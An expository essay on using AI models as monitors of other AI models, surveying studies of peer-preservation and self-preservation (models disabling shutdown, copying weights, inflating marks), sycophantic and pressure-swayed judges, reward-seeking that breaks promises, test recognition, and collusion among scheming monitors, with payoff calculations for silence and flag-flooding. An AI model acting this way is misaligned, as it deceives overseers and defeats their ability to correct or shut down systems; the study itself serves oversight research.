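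A monitor may also be lenient because of what will happen to the model it reports. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without being asked, all of them sometimes acted to save another model from shutdown, a behaviour the researchers call peer-preservation.

A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios in detail. The model under test works for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In one task it marks 20 answers by a second agent, and company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below 80%. Honest marking would put the second agent below that threshold. In another task it moves files off a server that is about to close, under rules that leave the second agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained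 model) behind for deletion. The model also finds a record of earlier games in which the two agents had to trust each other. The record gives the second agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported some of the rates. The most extreme were for Gemini 3 Flash, which disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro, which copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. The behaviour was weaker towards peers with a bad record, but every model still showed some of it. The presence of a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without.

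Claude Haiku 4.5 instead usually refused the task openly, called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. Inflated marks are more dangerous than refusals because they look like ordinary results, while an overseer can see a refusal and give the task to someone else.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models did this. They might be playing a role, imitating stories in their training text, overapplying a rule against causing harm, or acting on a real drive to preserve other models. The instructions may also have contributed. Research at Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped resisting their own shutdown when the prompt did not stress the importance of their goal. Song replied that her prompts contained no such language. But they did tell the models to make a plan, use a tool on every turn and carry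 on without asking permission, and the team itself calls this passage "agency-eliciting" in its follow-up. In the same follow-up, the team reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which developers use to run real agents, so it is harder to dismiss as a product of one artificial test environment.

Other researchers repeated part of the study with five of the models in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026). They confirmed that models protected their peers and, in most scenarios, protected trusted peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash in its original set-up and also got different results, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves now.

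The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI agent had. This counts against the idea that models specifically favour other models. But a monitor that protects everyone from low marks is as unreliable as one that protects only other models.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly varied who stood to lose from a decision. Agents labelled transcripts that would be used to train a deception probe. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the probe would monitor the agent doing the labelling, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. The models in this test favoured themselves, with much less sign that they favoured their peers. In another pair of scenarios, a cost cut would remove either the agent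 or an ordinary software tool. Agents resisted in 51% of episodes when the agent was at risk and in 64% when the tool was, so some apparent solidarity between models may just be an objection to the plan.

More severe consequences made agents less cooperative. Across the 15 models in this study, agents blocked a decision about themselves in 24% of episodes when it meant permanent deletion and in 12% when it meant a restricted mode. If monitors react to another model's fate in the same way, a developer could get more honest reports by responding to a flag first with a reversible step, such as a pause. The developer could also avoid telling the monitor what a flag will lead to, or that it has worked with the monitored model before.

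### Detectors that misread the behaviour

All of these rates depend on a program or model classifying what each agent did. In the peer-preservation experiments, fixed rules applied to the agent's actions detect whether it disabled a shutdown or copied weights, while GPT-4.1 mini reads the transcripts to extract the marks and identify refusals. The replication used the same method, with a manual check of 50 transcripts.

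Related experiments on covert scheming in 2026 showed that such scoring can go badly wrong. Researchers gave agents a scenario in which a harmful AI system was about to go into use. A standard detector, which looked for secret sabotage, found it in only 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, so the model seemed not to care. The researchers then built a classifier that also recognised open objections, and checked it against 35 transcripts that a person had labelled. It found that the model had responded in all 60 runs, and that in 88% of them it had objected openly in its report and recommended against using the system. The researchers had been about to drop another model, MiniMax-M3, from the study as inactive, but it responded about 80% of the time in the same scenario.

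The detector also raised false alarms. OpenAI's o1 appeared to misbehave much more often when it believed that nobody was testing it. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the test started with an empty results file, which the detector counted as a violation before the model had done anything. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false alarms. After the researchers corrected the error, o1's apparent scheming disappeared.

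These errors do not refute the peer-preservation results. Potter and colleagues count refusals separately, so they do not confuse an open objection with doing nothing. They also use rules to check whether a file has moved, which leaves less room for interpretation than a judge's opinion. The results on inflated marks are more vulnerable to such errors, because a model has to extract the score and the experimenters have to distinguish deliberate leniency from poor marking.

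Even a careful scoring scheme has to define what counts as resistance. In the SurvAIval study, Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates of self-preservation, at 61%. In 43% of those cases, it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the human had told the agent to decide, but they accept that it can be reasonable.

The same study shows why a monitor needs to check both what an agent says and what it does. In 35% of the cases that the judges counted as self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, so it would have looked obedient to a monitor that read only the conversation. When agents had to evaluate themselves, they often made the expected tool call but submitted a biased report. Checks on tool use alone caught about a quarter of those cases.

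## Monitors that say what the overseer wants to hear

Even a monitor that isn't trying to protect the model it examines may slant its report towards what the reader wants to hear. Models have been observed to show sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter the person asking. Cotra's "sycophant" is a hypothesis about motive, in which a model does everything to win its overseer's approval.

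A monitor that has a habit of agreeing with its overseer needs a cue about what the overseer thinks. If the overseer mentions that an agent has been reliable so far and then asks for a check, the monitor leans towards a clean report, and deleting the remark removes this bias. A sycophant in Cotra's sense would not need the remark. It would work out from its training which reports the overseer welcomes, and choose its accusations and evidence to suit. But it would also report accurately for as long as accuracy earned approval, so its record could be better than that of a well-meaning monitor with the habit.

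Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, remarked that people aren't motivated purely by approval, and she agreed. An adult who deceives the young heir has a family or projects of their own to look after, and wants more than the child's praise. Wiblin suggested that models might develop this pure motive by accident, because they differ from people. Cotra warned that such a model, with enough power, might force its overseer to approve, or replace the overseer with a copy that approves of everything.

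Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* connects Cotra's sycophant with reward-seeking, a newer term for pursuing whatever training rewards, and argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely try to score well in ways their developers did not intend, such as writing the expected test answers into their code or downplaying issues, which in a monitor would be a failure at its main task.

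### Why a sycophant might report a schemer

Cotra suggested rewarding a second model for pointing out flaws in a plan that the human had missed. The overseer would get the same report from a sycophant, which would expose a schemer for the credit, as from a saint, which would do so because it cares about the outcome. The sycophant also has little reason to help the schemer. Redwood Research describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, meaning the task it is working on now, so a schemer could not win its help by promising to share power next year.

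The argument assumes that the overseer rewards exposure and can check the charge. An invented set of rewards shows how much depends on the checking. Suppose that a flag earns the monitor 1 point if the overseer accepts it and costs 1 point if not, and that silence earns 0. If the overseer accepts a true charge with probability v, the flag is worth on average:

v × 1 + (1 − v) × (−1) = 2v − 1

At v = 0.9 the flag is worth 0.8 points, so the sycophant reports the schemer. At v = 0.4 it is worth −0.2, so the sycophant stays silent even when it is certain the accusation is true. An overseer who dislikes bad news lowers v even when the evidence stays the same.

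The same sum applies to false charges, because only the overseer's acceptance counts. If the overseer would accept a convincing false charge 70% of the time, making it is worth 0.4 points. The developer might try to encourage more reports by reducing the penalty for a rejected flag:

| Charge | Chance of acceptance | Worth if rejection costs 1 | Worth if rejection costs ¼ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True but hard to prove | 40% | −0.2 | 0.25 |
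| False but convincing | 70% | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| False and weak | 10% | −0.8 | −0.13 |

With the smaller penalty, the sycophant reports the true charge, but it also gains more from the convincing false one. No penalty would make it report the true charge and withhold the false one, because the overseer finds the false charge easier to believe. The penalty only sets how convincing a charge must be before the sycophant makes it. To separate true charges from false ones, the developer has to improve the checking.

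Asking for a probability instead of a flag helps a little. Suppose the monitor gives a probability of misbehaviour and is penalised by the squared difference between that number and the overseer's verdict (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent). It then does best by giving the probability that the overseer will find the other model guilty. In the example, a sycophant that is certain of guilt would answer 40%. This is more useful than no flag, since 40% might prompt someone to look again, but it is a forecast of the overseer's verdict rather than the monitor's own estimate of guilt.

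Overseers also miss some kinds of misbehaviour more often than others. If they overlook subtle offences, as in Cotra's example of the falsified financial records, a monitor trained on their reactions would learn to report crude cheating but not the subtle cases.

### Judges that give way

Experiments on sycophancy usually give a model a question with a known answer and then apply pressure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) varied only how the pressure reached the model. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and everyday reasoning. The researchers paired each answer with a different one that another model had given to the same question, and chose the cases so that the original answer was right about half the time.

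Sometimes they showed both answers side by side and asked the model to judge which was more accurate. In other trials the rival answer arrived as a follow-up message from the user. This message was either neutrally worded, with or without the other model's reasoning, or a blunt assertion. The figures are averages over the eight models, in per cent:

| How the rival answer arrived | Switched to it | Switched when originally right | Switched when originally wrong |
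|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Side by side, for judging | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| Neutral message with full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Neutral message with the answer only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "The answer should be C" | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 |

The last two messages contained the same information, a single letter, yet models gave up correct answers more than three times as often after the blunt one. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the neutral message also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account. Models varied a lot when the user asserted another answer, with GPT-4.1 giving up 46.6% of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 70B giving up 97.5%.

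Changing an answer is often right, and in every version of the challenge the share of wrong answers that models corrected was larger than the share of right answers they made wrong. The gap was 24.6 percentage points for side-by-side judging and 17.1 for the blunt assertion. All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini switched less often as judges than when they received the same reasoning in a follow-up message.

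An overseer who replies to a flag with "this should be fine" may get a retraction that gives almost no information about the transcript. This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge their own earlier work too leniently, because a model can overrate its work when nobody objects and still abandon it as soon as somebody does. Both problems are reasons to ask for the verdict in a new conversation.

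The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and exam questions differ from the agent transcripts that monitors read. Security reviews are closer to a monitor's work. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, keeping the code the same while changing the surrounding text. One version of the prompt asked the model to verify that the code met security standards, and another asked it to identify security threats. Other prompts included an earlier analysis that had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable", or said that the code's author was either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.

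All eight models were susceptible, which the researchers measured as the change in the rate of flagging between the reassuring and the alarming version. The change averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. It was 1.3 to 2 times as large for flaws that a model could find only by reasoning about what the code does as for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern.

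With the alarming versions of the prompt, the models flagged more of the vulnerable code but also more of the safe code, and the share of correct flags hardly changed. The models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. A developer who counted only the extra catches would have wrongly concluded that the alarming prompt had improved the monitor.

Shahriar and colleagues do not call this sycophancy, because none of their prompts stated what the user believed. An earlier verdict is still a good clue to which answer people expect. Shahriar and colleagues also limited each explanation to ten words, and models with more room to reason might have been swayed less by the earlier verdict. The evidence on stronger models is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a test by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models,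 but the test used only 100 samples.

Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict can also influence that verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from refusals to plainly harmful instructions. In some runs, the judges were also told in the prompt that models with low scores would be retrained or shut down. In others, they were told that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of people.

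The largest change was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of ambiguous responses unsafe when no consequences were mentioned and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide use. Gupta and colleagues suspect this leniency comes from a trained tendency to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. It doesn't look like a calculated attempt to protect another model, since a careful judge should have been stricter when high scores would lead to wide use.

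The average effect was small. The paper reports about three percentage points, but its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks average only about 1.6 points. Of 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, 46 showed a shift towards leniency, 16 showed a shift towards strictness and ten showed no change.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for any reference to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. If the result is right, a developer could not detect the bias by reading the judge's reasoning. But the complete absence of matches is a little suspicious, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which ought to turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

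### What o3 learned about its grader

In all these experiments the pressure was in the prompt. A sycophantic model would already have its own beliefs about the overseer, and those are harder to test. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed their grader wanted.

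The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs. The grader may be a program that scores answers in training or a monitor that watches the model in use. Their definition covers models that value approval for its own sake, like Cotra's sycophant, and schemers, which seek approval to protect some other goal. A high score therefore doesn't show which of the two a model is.

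The researchers taught the models beliefs about what graders and users prefer by training them further on invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. Each preference took roughly 4,600 documents. These described only what people or graders liked, not how a model had responded, so that the model could not imitate an example. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preference in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

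The opposing preference is essential. In early trials the documents described what only one party wanted, and models inferred that the others wanted it too. Writing code in the grader's favourite style could then have been an attempt to please the user. With the two in conflict, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it and the user does not − rate of the same style when the preferences are reversed

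A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers also replaced the user with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, with a fictional European law.

The researchers checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style choice rose from 33 percentage points before training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, which picked up the cheating less strongly, it rose from 2 to 15. The results were less clear for models trained to please one particular party. The method identified the right party for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of four tests it placed the user-pleasing model slightly on the grader's side.

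Højmark and colleagues then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

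Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The figures are the share of trials in which the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
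|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model would face bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

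The 9% is as important as the 87% for anyone designing a monitor. The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. This partly supports the case for sycophants, because a developer who reliably rewarded true reports might get them. But it also means the model's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader.

However, none of these models was working as a monitor, and the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds that the documents needed many revisions before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, the reason might be that the teaching had failed.

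Reading the reasoning would not have revealed all of this behaviour. In tests designed to bring it out, the early and late snapshots discussed their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Hiding the expected answer

The easiest remedy is to remove the cues. A developer can ask for each verdict in a new conversation and leave out earlier verdicts, the author's name, the consequences of a flag and any sign of the overseer's view. Kim and Khashabi's results support this, since side-by-side judging gave the largest net gain in accuracy. Removing a cue seems to work better than warning the monitor about it. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment on code review in which separating the code from comments the reviewer could not verify worked better than telling the reviewer to distrust them.

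Some cues, such as an agent's comments and its summary of its own work, are also evidence. They may be misleading, like the "performance trick" that METR's monitor accepted, but they may also contain a contradiction that reveals the misbehaviour. A developer could have one monitor read the transcript without them and another read it in full, then investigate cases where their verdicts differ. A monitor's instructions can't be entirely neutral, because asking it to look for misbehaviour suggests that there is some. It is more practical to keep the wording fixed and set the threshold for that wording.

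Hiding the answer the overseer wants addresses a monitor's habit of repeating it, but does little about the monitor's motive to please. The snapshots of o3 acted on beliefs they had acquired in training, without being told in the prompt what the grader wanted. A monitor that had learned from thousands of training examples that its overseer rejects a certain type of accusation would not need to be told again in its prompt.

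### Paying for the truth

Developers can also change what earns a reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when that takes few resources, and withholding it if developers notice them acting dangerously. This would leave a reward-seeking AI with less to gain from taking power and might make it more willing to reveal motives its developers did not intend. Developers might similarly give a monitor full marks for every report that nobody has shown to be false. The monitor would then lose nothing by reporting bad news. But it would earn as much by staying silent as by doing a difficult investigation, so it would have no incentive to look hard.

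A developer who wants effort as well as honesty has to reward correct reports, which requires knowing the truth in at least some cases. One way is to plant transcripts, some with misbehaviour and some without, and mix them with the real ones. Take the earlier rewards of plus and minus 1, and suppose that the developer pays according to the truth in a share t of cases and according to the overseer's verdict in the rest. The two difficult charges in the table are then worth:

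true charge that the overseer accepts 40% of the time: t − 0.2 × (1 − t)

false charge that the overseer accepts 70% of the time: −t + 0.4 × (1 − t)

Making the true charge raises the monitor's expected reward once t exceeds 17%, and making the false one lowers it once t exceeds 29%. A developer who knew the truth in 30% of cases could therefore make honesty the better choice for the monitor on both charges, even if the overseer still misjudged the rest. Planting that many transcripts would be expensive, but a share of about 4% would be enough if the rewards and penalties in the planted cases were ten times as large.

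This works only if the monitor can't tell which cases are planted. If it can, it will report honestly on those cases, score perfectly, and please the overseer on all the others. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models recognised similar tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's wishes as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. They also cite an Anthropic model that had gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

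Planted cases also contain only misbehaviour somebody thought of. If the developer never plants a certain kind of sabotage, t is zero for charges of that kind, and the overseer's opinion again determines their value.

The developer can avoid disguising anything by waiting for real cases to resolve. For example, exploiting a reported security hole in a test confirms it, and an audit may settle a charge of false accounting. The same formulas apply, with t now being the chance that the truth becomes known. In training, the developer can store the monitor's reports and score them months later. But once the monitor is in use, a promised bonus would have little effect on a model that cares only about its current episode.

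In many cases, though, the truth never emerges. If a flag leads the developer to stop an agent before it acts, the misbehaviour that would have confirmed the flag never happens. If a monitor stays silent about misbehaviour that nobody discovers, its silence looks correct and earns the same reward as correctly reporting that an agent did nothing wrong. The truth is also least likely to emerge about the subtlest misbehaviour, which the overseer was already least likely to believe had happened. Both t and v are low in those cases, so a sycophantic monitor would still do best by saying nothing.

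## If every model is a schemer

A sycophantic monitor stays silent when it expects no credit for a report, but a scheming monitor might stay silent even if the overseer would reward the report generously, because it wants something the overseer would never give it. If only one of several monitors is a schemer, the others can still alert the developer, but if every capable model is a schemer, they may all stay silent, and the developer will see the same clean record as if nothing were wrong. In an April 2026 interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Wiblin predicted that companies would automate AI research and reassure people by saying, "We got the AI to monitor itself, and it didn't flag anything."

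The argument that this could happen runs as follows:

1. Developers train all capable models in similar ways, and this training gives each model a hidden goal that nobody intended.
2. Each model serves its own goal better if nobody catches the others.
3. The models can act alike without exchanging messages, because each can work out what the others will do.
4. Therefore no monitor reports misbehaviour, however many monitors the developer uses.

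The conclusion does not hold if even one honest monitor notices the misbehaviour and the developer acts on its report. The chance of having an honest monitor depends heavily on whether the models' motives have a common cause.

### One cause or five

Suppose a developer uses five monitors and believes that each has a 20% chance of being a schemer. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five are schemers is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every company uses, means that either all five are schemers or none are, the probability is 20%. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of such a shared cause, and otherwise assumes independence, the probability is about 2%, roughly 60 times what it would be if the chances were certainly independent.

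The voting rule matters as long as some of the monitors are honest. In this table the honest monitors each catch 80% of misbehaviour and make their mistakes independently, while the schemers never flag anything:

| Schemers among the five | Caught by a majority vote | Caught if any flag counts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 94% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 51% | 99% |
| 3 | 0% | 96% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% |
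| 5 | 0% | 0% |

When three of the five monitors are schemers, the two honest ones cannot form a majority, but the "any flag" rule still catches 96% of the misbehaviour. No voting rule works when all five are schemers.

Schemers could also attack the "any flag" rule by flagging too many transcripts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad and the two honest monitors each have a 5% false-alarm rate. Together they flag 96 bad transcripts and about 965 innocent ones, so 9% of their flags are right. If each of the three schemers then flags another 1,000 innocent transcripts, the share falls to about 2%, and the reviewers may run out of time before they reach the real cases. A developer could limit the number of flags each monitor can raise, or give less weight to monitors whose flags are repeatedly wrong. The second remedy works only if the reviewers can tell which flags are wrong.

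A shared cause of scheming does even more damage if it also affects the monitored model. With independent motives, each monitor has a 64% chance of being honest and noticing a given offence, so the "any flag" rule would on average catch 99.4% of a scheming model's misbehaviour. If one cause determines whether all six models scheme, the monitors are honest only when the monitored model is too, and the panel would catch none of a schemer's misbehaviour. It might still do well at catching ordinary mistakes, which would make it look reliable.

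### Whether training produces schemers

In her 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra gave two reasons why schemers might be common. Almost any goal other than a real wish to help people could lead a capable model to scheme. A scheming motive might also be simpler for a neural network to represent. She thought the first point could be a big problem, but she was sceptical of reasoning about AI psychology that nobody tries to test with experiments.

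Later experiments give the first premise some support. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to scheme. Scheming here includes pretending to lack an ability or sabotaging their set-up. According to a later 80,000 Hours interview with Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, the training greatly reduced scheming but did not eliminate it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?* adds that the training worked almost as well on a model that researchers had first trained to pursue a particular subversive goal. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model with a hidden goal can still be corrected. But even after the training, models sometimes explicitly decided to break their rules and hide what they were doing.

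These results show that current models can scheme in some test situations. That is much weaker than the premise that every capable model has a lasting goal of its own and behaves well to protect it. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks without, as far as anyone could tell, having such a goal. According to METR, most of these agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the program they thought would score them. They often knew that the attack was outside their instructions, and they frequently reasoned about evading automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. This is closer to reward-seeking than to scheming.

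About 95% of those agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so the incident is also weak evidence about whether models from different developers share a motive. For copies of one model, a shared cause is practically certain, because they have the same weights and would all have any hidden goal that training produced.

In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that developers might build some models without the kind of goal that makes scheming worthwhile. A short-sighted model might want power only over the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well now in order to take control next year. An unambitious model might have an unintended goal it can easily satisfy. A narrow model might know a great deal about software but too little about people to deceive them. Karnofsky expects models without such limits to be more useful in the end, so companies would have to keep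 using the limited ones for monitoring even when better models were available.

### What a monitor gains by staying silent

A hidden goal doesn't by itself give a monitor a reason to protect another model. Two schemers may have incompatible goals, and one could earn the developer's trust by exposing the other. The second premise holds only if staying silent serves the monitor's goal better than whatever the developer offers for a report.

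*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that these arrangements would fail with sufficiently capable models. In its analogy, a few children nominally govern a city of sociopaths, who start out in rival factions. The children pay informers from a great chest of treasure, which works only until the sociopaths are able to seize the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would be greatest when people use AI to solve the alignment problem. Models with goals of their own would then search especially hard for a way to cooperate, because a superintelligence that truly served people would end their chances of ever taking control.

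A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that a monitor earns *r* points for reporting a plot. If it stays silent and all the other monitors do too, the plot succeeds and the monitor gains *B* points. If it stays silent and another monitor reports, it loses *c* points. Let *q* be the probability that all the others stay silent. Silence is the better choice when:

q × B − (1 − q) × c > r, which is the same as q > (r + c) ÷ (B + c)

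Here are the results if *r* and *c* are both 1. The last two columns assume that the other monitors decide independently:

| Value of a successful plot (B) | Needed chance that all others stay silent | Needed chance for each of 4 others | Needed chance for each of 19 others |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 21% | 72% |

Eric Drexler has argued for decades that people could safely use AI systems they do not trust. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists six conditions that help collusion. Two of them are a small number of participants and "insensitivity to defectors", which means that a plot can succeed even if some participants refuse to join. A developer can reverse both conditions, making collusion harder, by using many critics and investigating whatever any one of them reports.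 In the table, going from four other monitors to 19 makes silence a much worse choice for a monitor.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the size of the prize. If a successful plot is worth 1,000 times the reward for reporting it, a monitor should stay silent even if it thinks each of four others has only a one in four chance of doing the same. The developer could offer a larger reward, but nothing it can offer compares with control of the world. So the two sides may be right about different models. Drexler's reply is convincing for a monitor that could gain only a little from a plot, as seems likely for today's models, but it becomes less convincing as the possible gain grows.

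Rival goals would also help, but mainly when the prize is small. If five schemers have to split a prize of 10 points, each gets 2 instead of 10, and the chance that all the others stay silent has to be 67% rather than 18% before staying silent is worthwhile. If they split 1,000 points, the required chance rises only from 0.2% to 1%.

There is some evidence that models protect one another without any such bargain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes protected even a peer they recognised as uncooperative, which is hard to explain as returning a favour. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help what they called the "collective". The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* discusses whether this was a sacrifice, since many of the volunteers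 believed they had already failed. One agent that had started a series of these experiments withdrew when its own turn came because it judged the risk to its task too high, and a developer who wants monitors to inform on one another would want more of this self-interest.

### Acting together without messages

Copies of one model could satisfy the third premise quite easily. If five copies read the same transcript under the same instructions, each can predict the others' decisions from its own. The independent columns in the table then no longer apply, and adding copies doesn't make silence riskier.

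Models with different training would find it harder to collude. A schemer among them may not know which of the others are schemers, and asking would expose it. It also has to guess which offences the others would cover up and which they would report to maintain their reputations. The other four conditions on Drexler's list make such guesses easier: similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated decisions in which the participants can observe one another, and common knowledge of the whole situation. A developer can remove much of this help by giving the monitors different information, limiting their communication to a few controlled channels, and having them judge each case without any memory of earlier ones. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since varied critics find more errors and fixed models give more stable results.

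Yudkowsky and Soares reply that models can already send one another secret messages, even after separate training. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a second page of their supplement, describes more powerful methods. Models might inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or together build a new model that they both trust to represent them. People could not take part in such deals because they could not tell an honest design from a treacherous one. These methods would require access that a monitor reading transcripts does not normally have. They are therefore a better objection to letting superintelligent models operate freely within a company than to today's monitoring, for which secret messages are the more immediate problem.

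The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for each side. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 went on to join the attack. This counts against any plan that relies on controlling communication. However, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to do this and still sometimes got in each other's way, so the incident does not show that models can coordinate without communicating.

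They also failed to report one another. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to the hacking or cheating and found between three and six cases, but none of those agents went through with it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board instead. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors, and according to one researcher, OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain situations. A model with clear instructions to report might therefore behave better, but developers can't expect a model to report misbehaviour merely because it knows that something is wrong.

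Warning models that someone is watching may not help much. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studied AI agents that make market decisions and found that such warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly. Agents that the researchers had implicitly prompted to collude did so significantly more after being told that their thoughts would be monitored. Other researchers set up groups of agents to collude, then test whether monitors notice, as in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026).

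Karnofsky takes a position between the two sides. He hopes that using a variety of models will help, because a powerful schemer would have to deceive many other models as well as people, and could not easily predict some of those models' strengths and weaknesses. But he also fears that models could eventually coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, perhaps soon after a period in which the method had worked well. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Those odds cover much more than collusion, but similar uncertainty seems right here. Drexler's conditions are achievable for a group of monitors that only answer questions, but much harder to maintain for agents that work together for days.

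### Why good test results are weak evidence

A developer could try to find out which monitors are schemers by giving them planted cases of misbehaviour. Suppose that an honest monitor catches each planted case 98% of the time, so that it has a 67% chance of catching all 20 in a test. The developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the monitor is a schemer. What a perfect score then shows depends on how well a schemer can recognise the test:

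| How many planted cases a schemer recognises | Its chance of a perfect score | Suspicion after a perfect score |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of them | 67% | 20% |
| Nine in ten, staying silent on the rest | 8% | 3% |

In the first row, the schemer reports exactly as an honest monitor would, so the perfect score gives the developer no information about its motives. More planted cases of the same kind would not help. In the second row, the same score is quite strong evidence of honesty.

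Hobbhahn's team found that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, and tended to scheme less when they did. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes models that pretended to comply only when they expected to be monitored. A fall in measured scheming after training could therefore mean that models have become more honest, better at spotting tests, or both.

Realistic tests also help even if they never expose a schemer. A cautious schemer that can't tell whether a case is real may report it to be safe, as an honest monitor would. This should keep it useful on cases that resemble the tests. But tests give little protection in situations the developer can't imitate convincingly, such as a real opportunity to take control of the company's computers, where a schemer would have the most to gain.

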